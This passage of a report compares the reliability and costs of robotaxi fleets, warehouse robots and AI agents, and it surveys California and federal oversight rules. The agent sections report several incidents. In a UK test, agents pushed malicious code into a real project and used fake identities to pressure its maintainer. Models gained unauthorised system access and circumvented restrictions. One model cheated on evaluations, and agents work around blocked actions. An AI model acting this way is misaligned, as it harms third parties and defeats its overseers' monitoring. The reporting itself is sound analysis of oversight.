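A company filing gives firmer figures for China. Pony AI (2026), a Chinese robotaxi operator, reported that its service broke even per vehicle in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. According to MarketBeat (2026), each car was then completing about 23 to 25 orders and bringing in 338 to 394 yuan a day. That is about 15 yuan ($2.10) per ride, which is also roughly what each ride cost if revenue just covered costs.

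This figure has two limitations. Companies choose which costs to include when they calculate whether a vehicle breaks even, and they normally leave out research and head-office costs. Pony's partners also pay for some of the vehicles. Pony as a whole lost 1.2 billion yuan in 2025 before certain accounting items, over 30% more than in 2024, while its robotaxis brought in 116 million yuan (Caixin Global's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026)).

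Development costs also dominate at Alphabet. Hong reported that the division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo provided roughly half a million rides a week, or about 6.5 million in the quarter. If the whole loss were Waymo's, which it isn't, it would come to about $315 a ride. Remote help, at 88 cents a ride, accounts for almost none of the loss.

### When a fleet stops earning

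Suspensions cost a robotaxi company far more than ordinary interventions, which are cheap. Waymo's fleet gave about 57,000 rides a day in February. At an assumed $20 a ride, each day without service would cost about $1.1 million in revenue. A 124-day suspension, as long as the one in Wuhan, would cost about $140 million.

An operator can use these figures to estimate how much to spend on standby staff. Employing another 70 remote agents around the clock would cost about $50,000 a day, or $18 million a year, which equals the revenue from 16 days of service. The extra agents would be worth their wages if they prevented a 16-day suspension each year, or one as long as Wuhan's every seven or eight years. The agents would not help if the cars lost their connection.

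An operator that considers only its own losses will employ too few people, because much of the harm falls on others. Suppose a stopped car delays 100 people by five minutes each. At $20 an hour, their time is worth about $167. Three minutes of a remote agent's time might have prevented the delay and would have cost $1.50. Delays to ambulances and fire crews, like those in San Francisco, are much more serious and harder to price. Fines, permit conditions or charges for blocking a road would make operators bear more of these costs.

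### Did unreliability close Cruise?

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion in Cruise. Paul Jacobson, GM's finance chief, said that continuing would need much more time and money, and that closing the service would cut annual spending of about $2 billion by more than half (S&P Global). General Motors' *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025) lists a $0.5 billion charge for the decision, a small part of what GM had spent.

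GM said it would stop funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, because of the cost of growth and stronger competition (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). Mary Barra, the chief executive, told analysts that deploying, maintaining and expanding a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital" (RetailWire, 2024, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*).

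The cost of frequent remote help can't explain the closure. Cruise said its cars received help 2–4% of the time. If a remote helper costs $30 an hour and a car averages 12 miles an hour, that help costs 5 to 10 cents a mile, or perhaps twice as much with waiting time. At 10 cents a mile, a fleet would have to drive 10 billion miles a year to spend $1 billion on remote help.

A single serious failure is a more likely contributor to GM's withdrawal. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and KQED links the withdrawal to that collision and the loss of Cruise's California permits. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for giving a false account of the crash, according to a headline in AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). The fine was trivial compared with GM's investment, and losing its permits and public trust cost Cruise far more, because it stopped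 earning fares but still had to pay for its engineers and cars while Waymo continued to expand. GM had once expected Cruise to bring in $1 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

GM might have closed Cruise even without the crash, since it would still have faced years of losses. The crash, and how Cruise's staff handled it, probably led GM to close it sooner. Cruise is therefore a better example of what a safety failure can cost than of what ordinary downtime costs.

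### Did unreliability close Kroger's warehouses?

The American supermarket chain Kroger equipped its automated warehouses with Ocado's robots. In January 2026 it closed three warehouses, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, and cancelled a fourth that had not yet opened. In its annual report, Kroger (2026) recorded a charge of $2.5 billion, mostly for assets it no longer expected to earn back their cost. The charge included about $350 million paid to Ocado. Ocado's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025) had first put the compensation for the three closures alone at more than $250 million.

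Kroger reported that the closed sites "had not met operational or financial expectations". "Operational" could include breakdowns, but most of the other evidence points to too few orders. Ron Sargent, then interim chief executive, said the sites did better in densely populated areas with strong demand and worse where customers were slower to adopt the service (Supply Chain Dive). Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive that the warehouses were "just not processing enough orders to pay for all that technology investment". Vans also had to travel a long way to each customer.

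*Kroger Finally Comes Clean About Ocado Failure* (2025), a column in Food Trade News, describes the same problem from outside. The columnist says he watched the Maryland warehouse for four hours one afternoon in July 2023, soon after it opened, and counted about a dozen delivery vehicles leaving. One afternoon at a new site proves little by itself, but he went back over the next two years and still found traffic well below what he thought the site needed.

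Demand for online groceries was weak only in some places. Kroger sold more than $16 billion of goods online in its 2025 financial year, and those sales grew by 20% in the final quarter. But customers increasingly wanted fast delivery, which nearby shops could provide in as little as 30 minutes. Kroger expected that closing the three sites and delivering more from shops would raise its online profit by about $400 million in 2026 (*Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

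The accounts also show that Kroger expected every automated warehouse, including the five in denser markets that stayed open, to generate less cash than the site's value in its books. Kroger evidently thought those five were still worth running even though they would not recover what it had spent on them.

A robot with no orders to fill costs its owner as much as a broken one. If weak demand cut the invented robot's productive hours from 60% to 20%, its price and maintenance would come to $17.12 per productive hour instead of $5.71, even if it never failed. Kroger had too little demand for its machines, and better reliability would not have solved that. Buying too many machines can cost far more than losing a building full of them. Kroger's charge was more than ten times what Ocado lost in 2019 from the Andover fire.

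### Do costs fall with scale?

Companies often reply that these costs are high only because their fleets are small. Some evidence supports this. Waymo's empty miles per trip fell by almost half as its California service grew, and a large pool of remote workers can stay busier than a small one without making cars wait longer. Pony AI says its seventh-generation cars broke even in both Chinese cities within four months of launch. Wang Haojun, a Pony executive quoted by Longport, argues that a driverless service depends mainly on its scale and on how many cars each remote worker supports.

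Engineering costs per mile fall fastest as a fleet grows, because a company develops a software fix only once. A $10 million fix would cost about 5 cents a mile in the first year for a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 69,000 miles a year. For 30,000 cars, it would cost about half a cent a mile.

Other costs rise with the fleet. If each car needs a tow every 50,000 miles, ten times as many cars need ten times as many tows, and the towing cost per mile falls only if crews travel shorter distances. A shared fault also becomes more expensive as the fleet grows, since one faulty update can stop 30,000 cars instead of 3,000.

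A growing fleet also takes time to cover fixed costs. If each of Pony's cars earned 50 yuan a day more than it cost to run, the company would need about 66,000 cars to cover a loss as large as its 2025 loss. It had 1,446 in March 2026 and plans to have more than 3,000 by the end of the year.

Adding machines lowers the cost of each ride or order only if customers use them. Waymo's rides grew along with its fleet, but Kroger built warehouses for more orders than it received.

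## Do AI agents that work on computers fail in the same way?

An AI agent that writes software or fills in forms fails more often on longer tasks, as a robot does on a longer shift, and a defect in its model affects every copy at once. Unlike a robot, it has no mechanical parts to wear out and can't block a road. The comparison with machines is weakest for errors that don't stop the agent. A jammed robot stands still until someone notices, but an agent may keep working for hours after a mistake, and the mistake may not be found until someone searches its records.

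### How long a task can an agent finish?

The most widely used measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers give each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and run each task six times. They then fit a curve of the agent's success rate against human completion time and find where it crosses 50% or 80%.

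A time horizon measures task difficulty, not running time. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and it typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Unlike most office work, the tasks used to measure horizons each have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.

Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge it. Its 80% horizon was far shorter. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizons at 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, before correcting an error in its method in March 2026.

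By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours.

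The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

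The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

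### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into other success rates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposed that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that the chance of failure per minute of human working time is constant. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. For a task of length T and a horizon of h:

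chance of success = 0.5^(T/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of 32-hour tasks and 6% of 64-hour tasks. It would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes.

Reliability engineers use this same exponential formula for machines with a constant failure rate, so we can convert a horizon into a mean time between failures (MTBF). The MTBF is the horizon, which is a half-life, divided by 0.693, so a 16-hour horizon gives an MTBF of 23 hours of human work. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, it fails about once every 6 hours of running time. It would have a 25% chance of running through an 8-hour night without failing.

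The model also implies that reliability improves as quickly as the horizon does. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, and agents would be as reliable on tasks of more than two hours as they are now on 14-minute tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

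### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve has an extra number, k, which is 1 if the failure rate stays constant during a task, below 1 if it falls, and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6.

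For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. The table applies both curves to a 16-hour horizon.

| Success rate wanted | Longest task if the failure rate is constant | Longest task if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

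The bottom row is a guess on either model. Ord points out that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Hamilton estimates a k of 0.37 for people, which would mean that a person with a 16-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks lasting less than a second. That seems absurd, which suggests the curve shouldn't be extended so far from the tasks METR measured.

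A deeper objection is that METR tests different tasks at different lengths, so its curve reflects both how an agent's failure rate changes during a task and how much tasks differ from one another. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 73% at one hour would give only 8% at eight hours. The agent's failure rate would appear to fall with task length because nearly all of its successes on long tasks would come from those with the 16-hour half-life.

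Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't show that the failure rate falls during a task, however precisely the curves are measured. Repeated attempts at the same task can show this. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the two successes should be harder than the single two-hour success, and if it rises, easier.

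When Zhao applied this test to METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In METR's older data, comparisons between runs started at different times suggested that the rate was not falling for any of the five strongest models. The newer data were less clear. The comparisons suggested the same for three of five models, but for none of ten models when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only the tasks that people had been timed on.

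The test depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as a consistent mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. A rising failure rate could mean that an agent's early mistakes cause later ones, or only that difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs. To find out which, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths. Until they do, a constant rate is a reasonable rough guide near the 50% horizon, and nobody knows what length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

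### Would it fail again on the same task?

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always succeeds on half the tasks, or that it succeeds on each task half the time. METR found a mixture of the two for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

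Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría, which found that an agent's horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding, is about 2.3 times shorter if it must succeed four times in a row. It would be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant and the tasks were equally difficult.

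This consistency makes retrying less useful. If each GPT-5 attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of tasks. With a third of tasks always succeeding, a third always failing and the mixed third succeeding half the time, three attempts raise its success rate only from 50% to 62.5%. Someone or something also has to recognise which attempt was right. Brightpick's warehouse arms seem to gain more from retrying, because a second try eliminates most of their failures.

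On the other hand, a manager can learn which tasks an agent always gets right and give it only those, as factories do with robots.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency from three other qualities: robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether a system can recognise that it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm a failure does). The paper argues that greater capability doesn't automatically improve reliability, so each quality needs its own test. An agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent. An agent with poor predictability won't ask for help when it needs it, like Waymo's cars in the closed freeway lanes.

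### From test tasks to real work

Agents do worse on real work than their horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its own coding agents affect its research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), so an average over both kinds of work would be a poor guide to either.

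Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such records with projections from benchmarks. He estimated that the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from a general index of AI capability, not a measurement by METR, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam also considers whether some of the real tasks were impossible, in which case failing them would be little evidence about the agents' ability. But 12 minutes is short even compared with OpenAI's other result. If agents succeed on 46% of three-hour tasks and fail at a constant rate, their 80% horizon should be about 50 minutes. Assuming the two figures describe similar agents, some short tasks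 must be much harder for the agents than the tasks' length implies.

The gap is probably widest where no computer can check the answer. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on the institute's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

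A success can be false even when a computer has checked it. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The model sometimes got the expected answers from the test environment instead of solving the task, and its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. A factory can also count a robot's misplaced parts as successes, but the robot doesn't look for ways to pass the inspection.

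### How often people step in

In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people used Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent act without their approval of each step in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. The longest uninterrupted runs lasted more than 40 minutes, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, presumably because they were watching for problems instead of approving every action.

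The agent also interrupts its own work. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the study, reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Counting only human interruptions would therefore miss about two-thirds of these pauses. Some of the pauses are to ask what the user wants, so they don't all indicate that the agent had failed.

Software companies have since automated much of this checking. Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users who have to approve every action get tired of it and stop paying close attention. People who monitor reliable machines have the same problem. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company announced that an automated check would review actions in the user's place, and that in its tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

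Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. Most blocks don't reach the user, because the agent can often find a safer way to continue. About 7% of chats that use the feature have at least one interruption. Converting that figure into a mean time between interventions would require knowing how long the chats last. The figure also excludes mistakes that the user had to correct afterwards.

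Those corrections can determine how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes and then needs a person to answer its questions for 3 minutes. By the fan-out formula for robots, one person could support about 14 such agents. If the person also spends 10 minutes checking each piece of work, the number falls to 4. A robot's owner can often see at a glance whether a box is on the conveyor, but reading a long change to a program takes much longer. Faster agents make this worse because they produce more work to check each hour.

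### When the model service stops

Most agents send their requests to a model that runs in a provider's data centres, so they stop working when the model is unavailable. If the model is available 99.5% of the time, it is down for about 44 hours a year, and every agent that relies on it stops at the same time. If an agent also needs a web service and a company database, each with the same availability, and the three fail independently, it can work only 98.5% of the time.

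This is a common-cause failure, like the lost connection that reportedly stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan. The consequences are usually milder because an agent that has saved its progress can resume when the service returns, and nobody has to travel to restart it. A company can also switch to another provider's model, although that model may behave differently on the same task.

A provider's uptime figure measures only whether the service responds. A model that answers every request promptly but gives worse answers after an update would still have 100% uptime. Users might need weeks to notice, and every agent running on that model would have the same fault.

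### Errors that nobody notices

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of several models with internet access. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created false online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

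The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute then searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. An ordinary uptime log would have looked normal during the incident, because the agents were running and making progress on what they treated as their task.

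Dunton writes that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that AISI described their behaviour as "novel and potentially deceptive". AISI also said that the test conditions don't reflect how customers use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved. Anthropic offers that model only by invitation, and without the safety classifiers included in its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. The test therefore can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. According to iTnews, AISI is adding real-time monitoring to its future tests. This should help people notice such actions sooner.

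Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had found similar cases in its own testing, in which several models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later said that all four known incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One setup mistake therefore affected several models, just as a shared fault can affect a whole fleet.

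People found the four incidents only when they searched old records. In a later search, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Agents have an advantage over most machines because their actions leave a written record that another program can read. But the record helps only if someone thinks to look for a particular kind of error.

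*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's sandbox, a walled-off computing environment, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach off-limits systems. They did find configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. An agent that uses such an error doesn't stop or raise an alarm, so the error can persist until someone looks for it.

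When a machine stops, the failure is usually obvious, but when an agent makes an error and keeps running, most of the time between the error and its repair may pass before anybody knows about it. Suppose a company's agents make one harmful change to its records every 30 days, and each takes 60 days to find. On average, the records will contain two such errors at any moment, even if staff can correct each one in five minutes. Finding each error within a day would cut the average to about 0.03, even if the agents were no more reliable.

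Low error rates can still produce many incidents because agents take many actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. If a long task takes 200 responses and the errors are independent, up to 2% of tasks could include a circumvention. A company running 10,000 such tasks a day could then have up to 200 incidents a day. The reported rate includes only the behaviour that the monitoring detected.

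Some of these rates are falling quickly. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The strength of the second result depends on the number of trials. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a violation would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%, and real tasks may lead a model to exceed its authorisation in ways that the test does not.

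### Restarting and stopping software

Once somebody knows about a failure, a user can restart a software agent in seconds, or run ten copies and keep the best result, while a technician may need 8 hours to repair a broken robot arm. Software also doesn't wear out, so its failure rate doesn't rise the way a machine's does near the end of its life, although a new model version or a redesigned website can cause new faults on any day.

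An agent can also check its own work. A coding agent can run a program's tests before it submits a change, and a second model can review what the first one did. A reviewer built on the same model may overlook a mistake for the same reason the agent made it, just as a backup machine can fail along with the main one if they share a power supply. An agent can also sometimes pass tests without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

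Stopping safely is harder for an AI agent on a computer than for a physical robot. A factory cell can cut the power to its arm, and a robotaxi tries to reach a minimal risk condition, ideally parked out of traffic. An agent that stops halfway through updating a customer database may leave some records in the old format and others in the new one. Stopping also doesn't undo emails or payments the agent has already sent. For some tasks, such as managing a live computer network, doing nothing can be as harmful as doing the wrong thing.

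The alternative is to stop the agent before it acts. Anthropic has built a program that monitors its tests for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This creates something like a safe stopped state, but only for dangers the program detects in time.

Ending the task also reduces output, so commercial tools usually let the agent continue. When Claude Code's automated check blocks a risky action, Claude looks for another approach, and Cursor's agent can likewise choose a different tool. This keeps interruptions rare, and the new approach is often harmless. But an agent that is good at finding alternatives may also work around a restriction that should have ended the task.

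## What oversight do these records justify?

Most of the detailed rules on how autonomous systems stop and get help concern robotaxis, whose failures on public roads get in other people's way. The rules differ over which failures companies must report, who may see the reports, and what a vehicle must do when nobody answers its request for help. Companies that use AI agents face similar choices, usually without a law to settle them.

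### What California makes companies report

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) began requiring reports on stoppage events in 2025. *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies to describe each stop of two minutes or more individually and to include stops of 30 seconds or more in their fleet-wide statistics. A stop counts if the car needs outside help to continue, even if only remote advice.

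The definition is a compromise. The commission's staff had proposed requiring a report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only cases where someone had to collect the car, because state rules require every car to be able to reach that condition and doing so often isn't a sign of trouble. San Francisco suggested that even a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful.

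The time limits filter out most routine advice. A company reports a car's request for help if the car waits three minutes for an answer, but not if an agent answers within seconds. A car could therefore ask for help on every trip and never appear in the figures, so they measure delay better than dependence on people.

For each longer stop, the company records details that an availability percentage leaves out, including the time and place, whether a passenger was aboard, and how the stop ended. It also reports whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a crosswalk, a railway or emergency crews. If staff had to go to the car, the company reports when they set out and arrived.

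### Who may see the reports

The commission postponed a ruling on whether companies can keep these reports secret. At a January 2026 conference, Waymo's representative declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled in the San Francisco blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo disclosed the total later that month, but not the details of each stop.

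Operators regard remote advice as a normal support function, and Waymo and an industry association told the commission that data on routine events could mislead the public. They have a good argument against publishing raw counts of requests. A car that requests advice whenever its confidence is low would look worse than one that proceeds without advice, so a public ranking could encourage companies to build the second kind.

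SFMTA says San Francisco needs the details of stoppage events for planning, because without them it can't compare the stops with the locations of fire stations, transit lines or emergency scenes. The agency wants the commission to promptly reject confidentiality claims for these events, because ride-hailing companies have been litigating similar claims for more than a decade.

The trade-secret argument is stronger for request rates, which might show competitors how mature a company's software is, than for the position of a car that anyone on the street could see. The risk that people will misread a figure is a reason to publish it with an explanation. In any case, cities could receive the times and places of long stops.

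The commission hasn't settled whether stoppage data should be confidential. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but not this question. Under a new state law, described in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must send the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) quarterly data from July 2028 on immobilised cars and how quickly technicians reach them. The department must publish summary statistics, but these may leave out where each car stopped.

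### Time limits in an emergency

The DMV adopted its own wider rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists training standards for remote workers, new data on immobilised vehicles, and deadlines for responding to emergency crews. According to Covington (2026), police have also been able since July to send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

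The department can now restrict a company's fleet size, speed, area or weather conditions without suspending its whole permit. The freeway ban on Waymo, which Kelety (2026) covers in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, was this kind of restriction.

*Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), written for an association of California cities, argued that companies had no legal duty to send anyone to a stuck car, which could leave emergency crews to deal with it. The new law, SB 1246, requires companies to send technicians immediately after a crash or an official request. If a whole fleet fails, they must also tell local authorities where the cars are.

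Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that cities will be able to seek penalties when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10,000. The table compares the new limits with San Francisco's records from the blackout.

| Duty | Limit | During the blackout |
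|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency crews | 30 seconds | One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold |
| Order cars out of a closed area | 2 minutes | A dispatcher was still on hold about a car blocking a fire crew 21 minutes after the first warning to avoid the area |
| Stop blocking emergency crews | 30 minutes before a penalty | An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late |

The penalty is small compared with the cost of avoiding it. One technician on duty around the clock at $30 an hour costs about $263,000 a year, as much as 26 maximum fines. The threat of a suspension is a much stronger deterrent, since Waymo would lose roughly $1.1 million in fares for a day without service, on the earlier estimate. The 30-second limit is easy to meet when few calls come in, so a regulator would learn more from a drill in which many calls arrive at once.

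### Staffing ratios and emergency plans

An earlier version of SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three vehicles, and technicians at the scene within ten minutes. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected that the ratio had no connection to how often the vehicles request help and that the ten-minute limit ignored distance and traffic.

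Under the rule, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 cars instead of about 70. At $30 an hour each, they would cost $30,000 an hour instead of $2,100. A company that halved its cars' requests for help would still need the same number of staff, so the rule would remove one of the main financial rewards for making cars more reliable.

The best argument for requiring a ratio of workers to vehicles is that it keeps people available for a surge. At one worker for every three vehicles, the 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area would have had 276 dedicated workers. But most of those workers would have had little to do on any other day. A limit on waiting time that also applies during a surge would give similar protection and let the company choose how to meet the limit.

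The legislature's summary of the final law contains no ratio. It requires enough "communications capacity" for the maximum number of remote sessions that may happen at once. If that term covers only network connections, the requirement would not have prevented the San Francisco backlog, which came from a shortage of available agents.

San Francisco has asked for broader oversight that would require each company to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet, consult local agencies about it, test it in exercises and update it as the fleet grows. Waymo's cars had nearly two stoppage events each during the blackout. At that rate, 3,000 cars in the area would have had about 5,800 events, and staff might have had to retrieve up to 230 cars.

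Fleet size is only a rough guide to the risk, because better software can reduce the number of stops per car. A plan would fit the risk more closely if it were based on how many cars could need help at once in a power cut, network failure or earthquake. San Francisco wants to make consultation compulsory because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit.

Local agencies have little influence under the current process. San Diego's transit agency protested Waymo's expansion, warning that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion in August and ruled the objection out of scope, because staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. Staff had, however, asked Waymo to explain how it would protect riders during major disruptions. A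 duty to consult cities about emergencies wouldn't create the patchwork of local rules that Waymo argued would result from giving them a veto.

### Federal proposals for remote workers

No US federal standard governs remote assistance. Senator Markey argues that one is needed because a remote worker's answer can determine what a car does, as it did when a Waymo car passed a school bus, and each company sets its own standards for those workers. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

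Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January 2026. It would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Congress.wiki recorded no progress on the bill after its introduction, and lists the objection that detailed records of vehicles and locations could reveal people's travel patterns. In March, his office promised another bill on where remote workers may be based, their qualifications, network delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Markey does not appear to have introduced it yet.

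The evidence supports the reporting proposals better than the limits on location and delay. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus worked in Michigan, so a ban on overseas agents would not have prevented it. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. Zoox reported a worst-case delay of 333 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 500. During the blackout, cars had trouble because they waited minutes for a person. A limit on waiting time and a published error rate would address more of the known failures.

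Other proposals differ in how they treat the two kinds of remote work. SB 1246 requires people who drive vehicles remotely to be in the United States and hold a suitable licence, but the legislature's summary doesn't extend these requirements to workers who only give advice. A bill on driverless trucks would require both groups to be in the country, according to Hoodline (2026). Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that a House committee advanced that bill with bipartisan support.

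The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has so far relied on pressure. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a July letter in which NHTSA told developers that driverless cars showed a "clear pattern" of interfering with emergency crews, but the letter set no performance standard. Three weeks later, NHTSA opened a consultation on new guidance that will cover remote assistance, and allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year. Representative Kevin Mullin has introduced a bill that would require emergency coordination nationwide, with the same 30-second and two-minute limits as California.

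### What a car must be able to do alone

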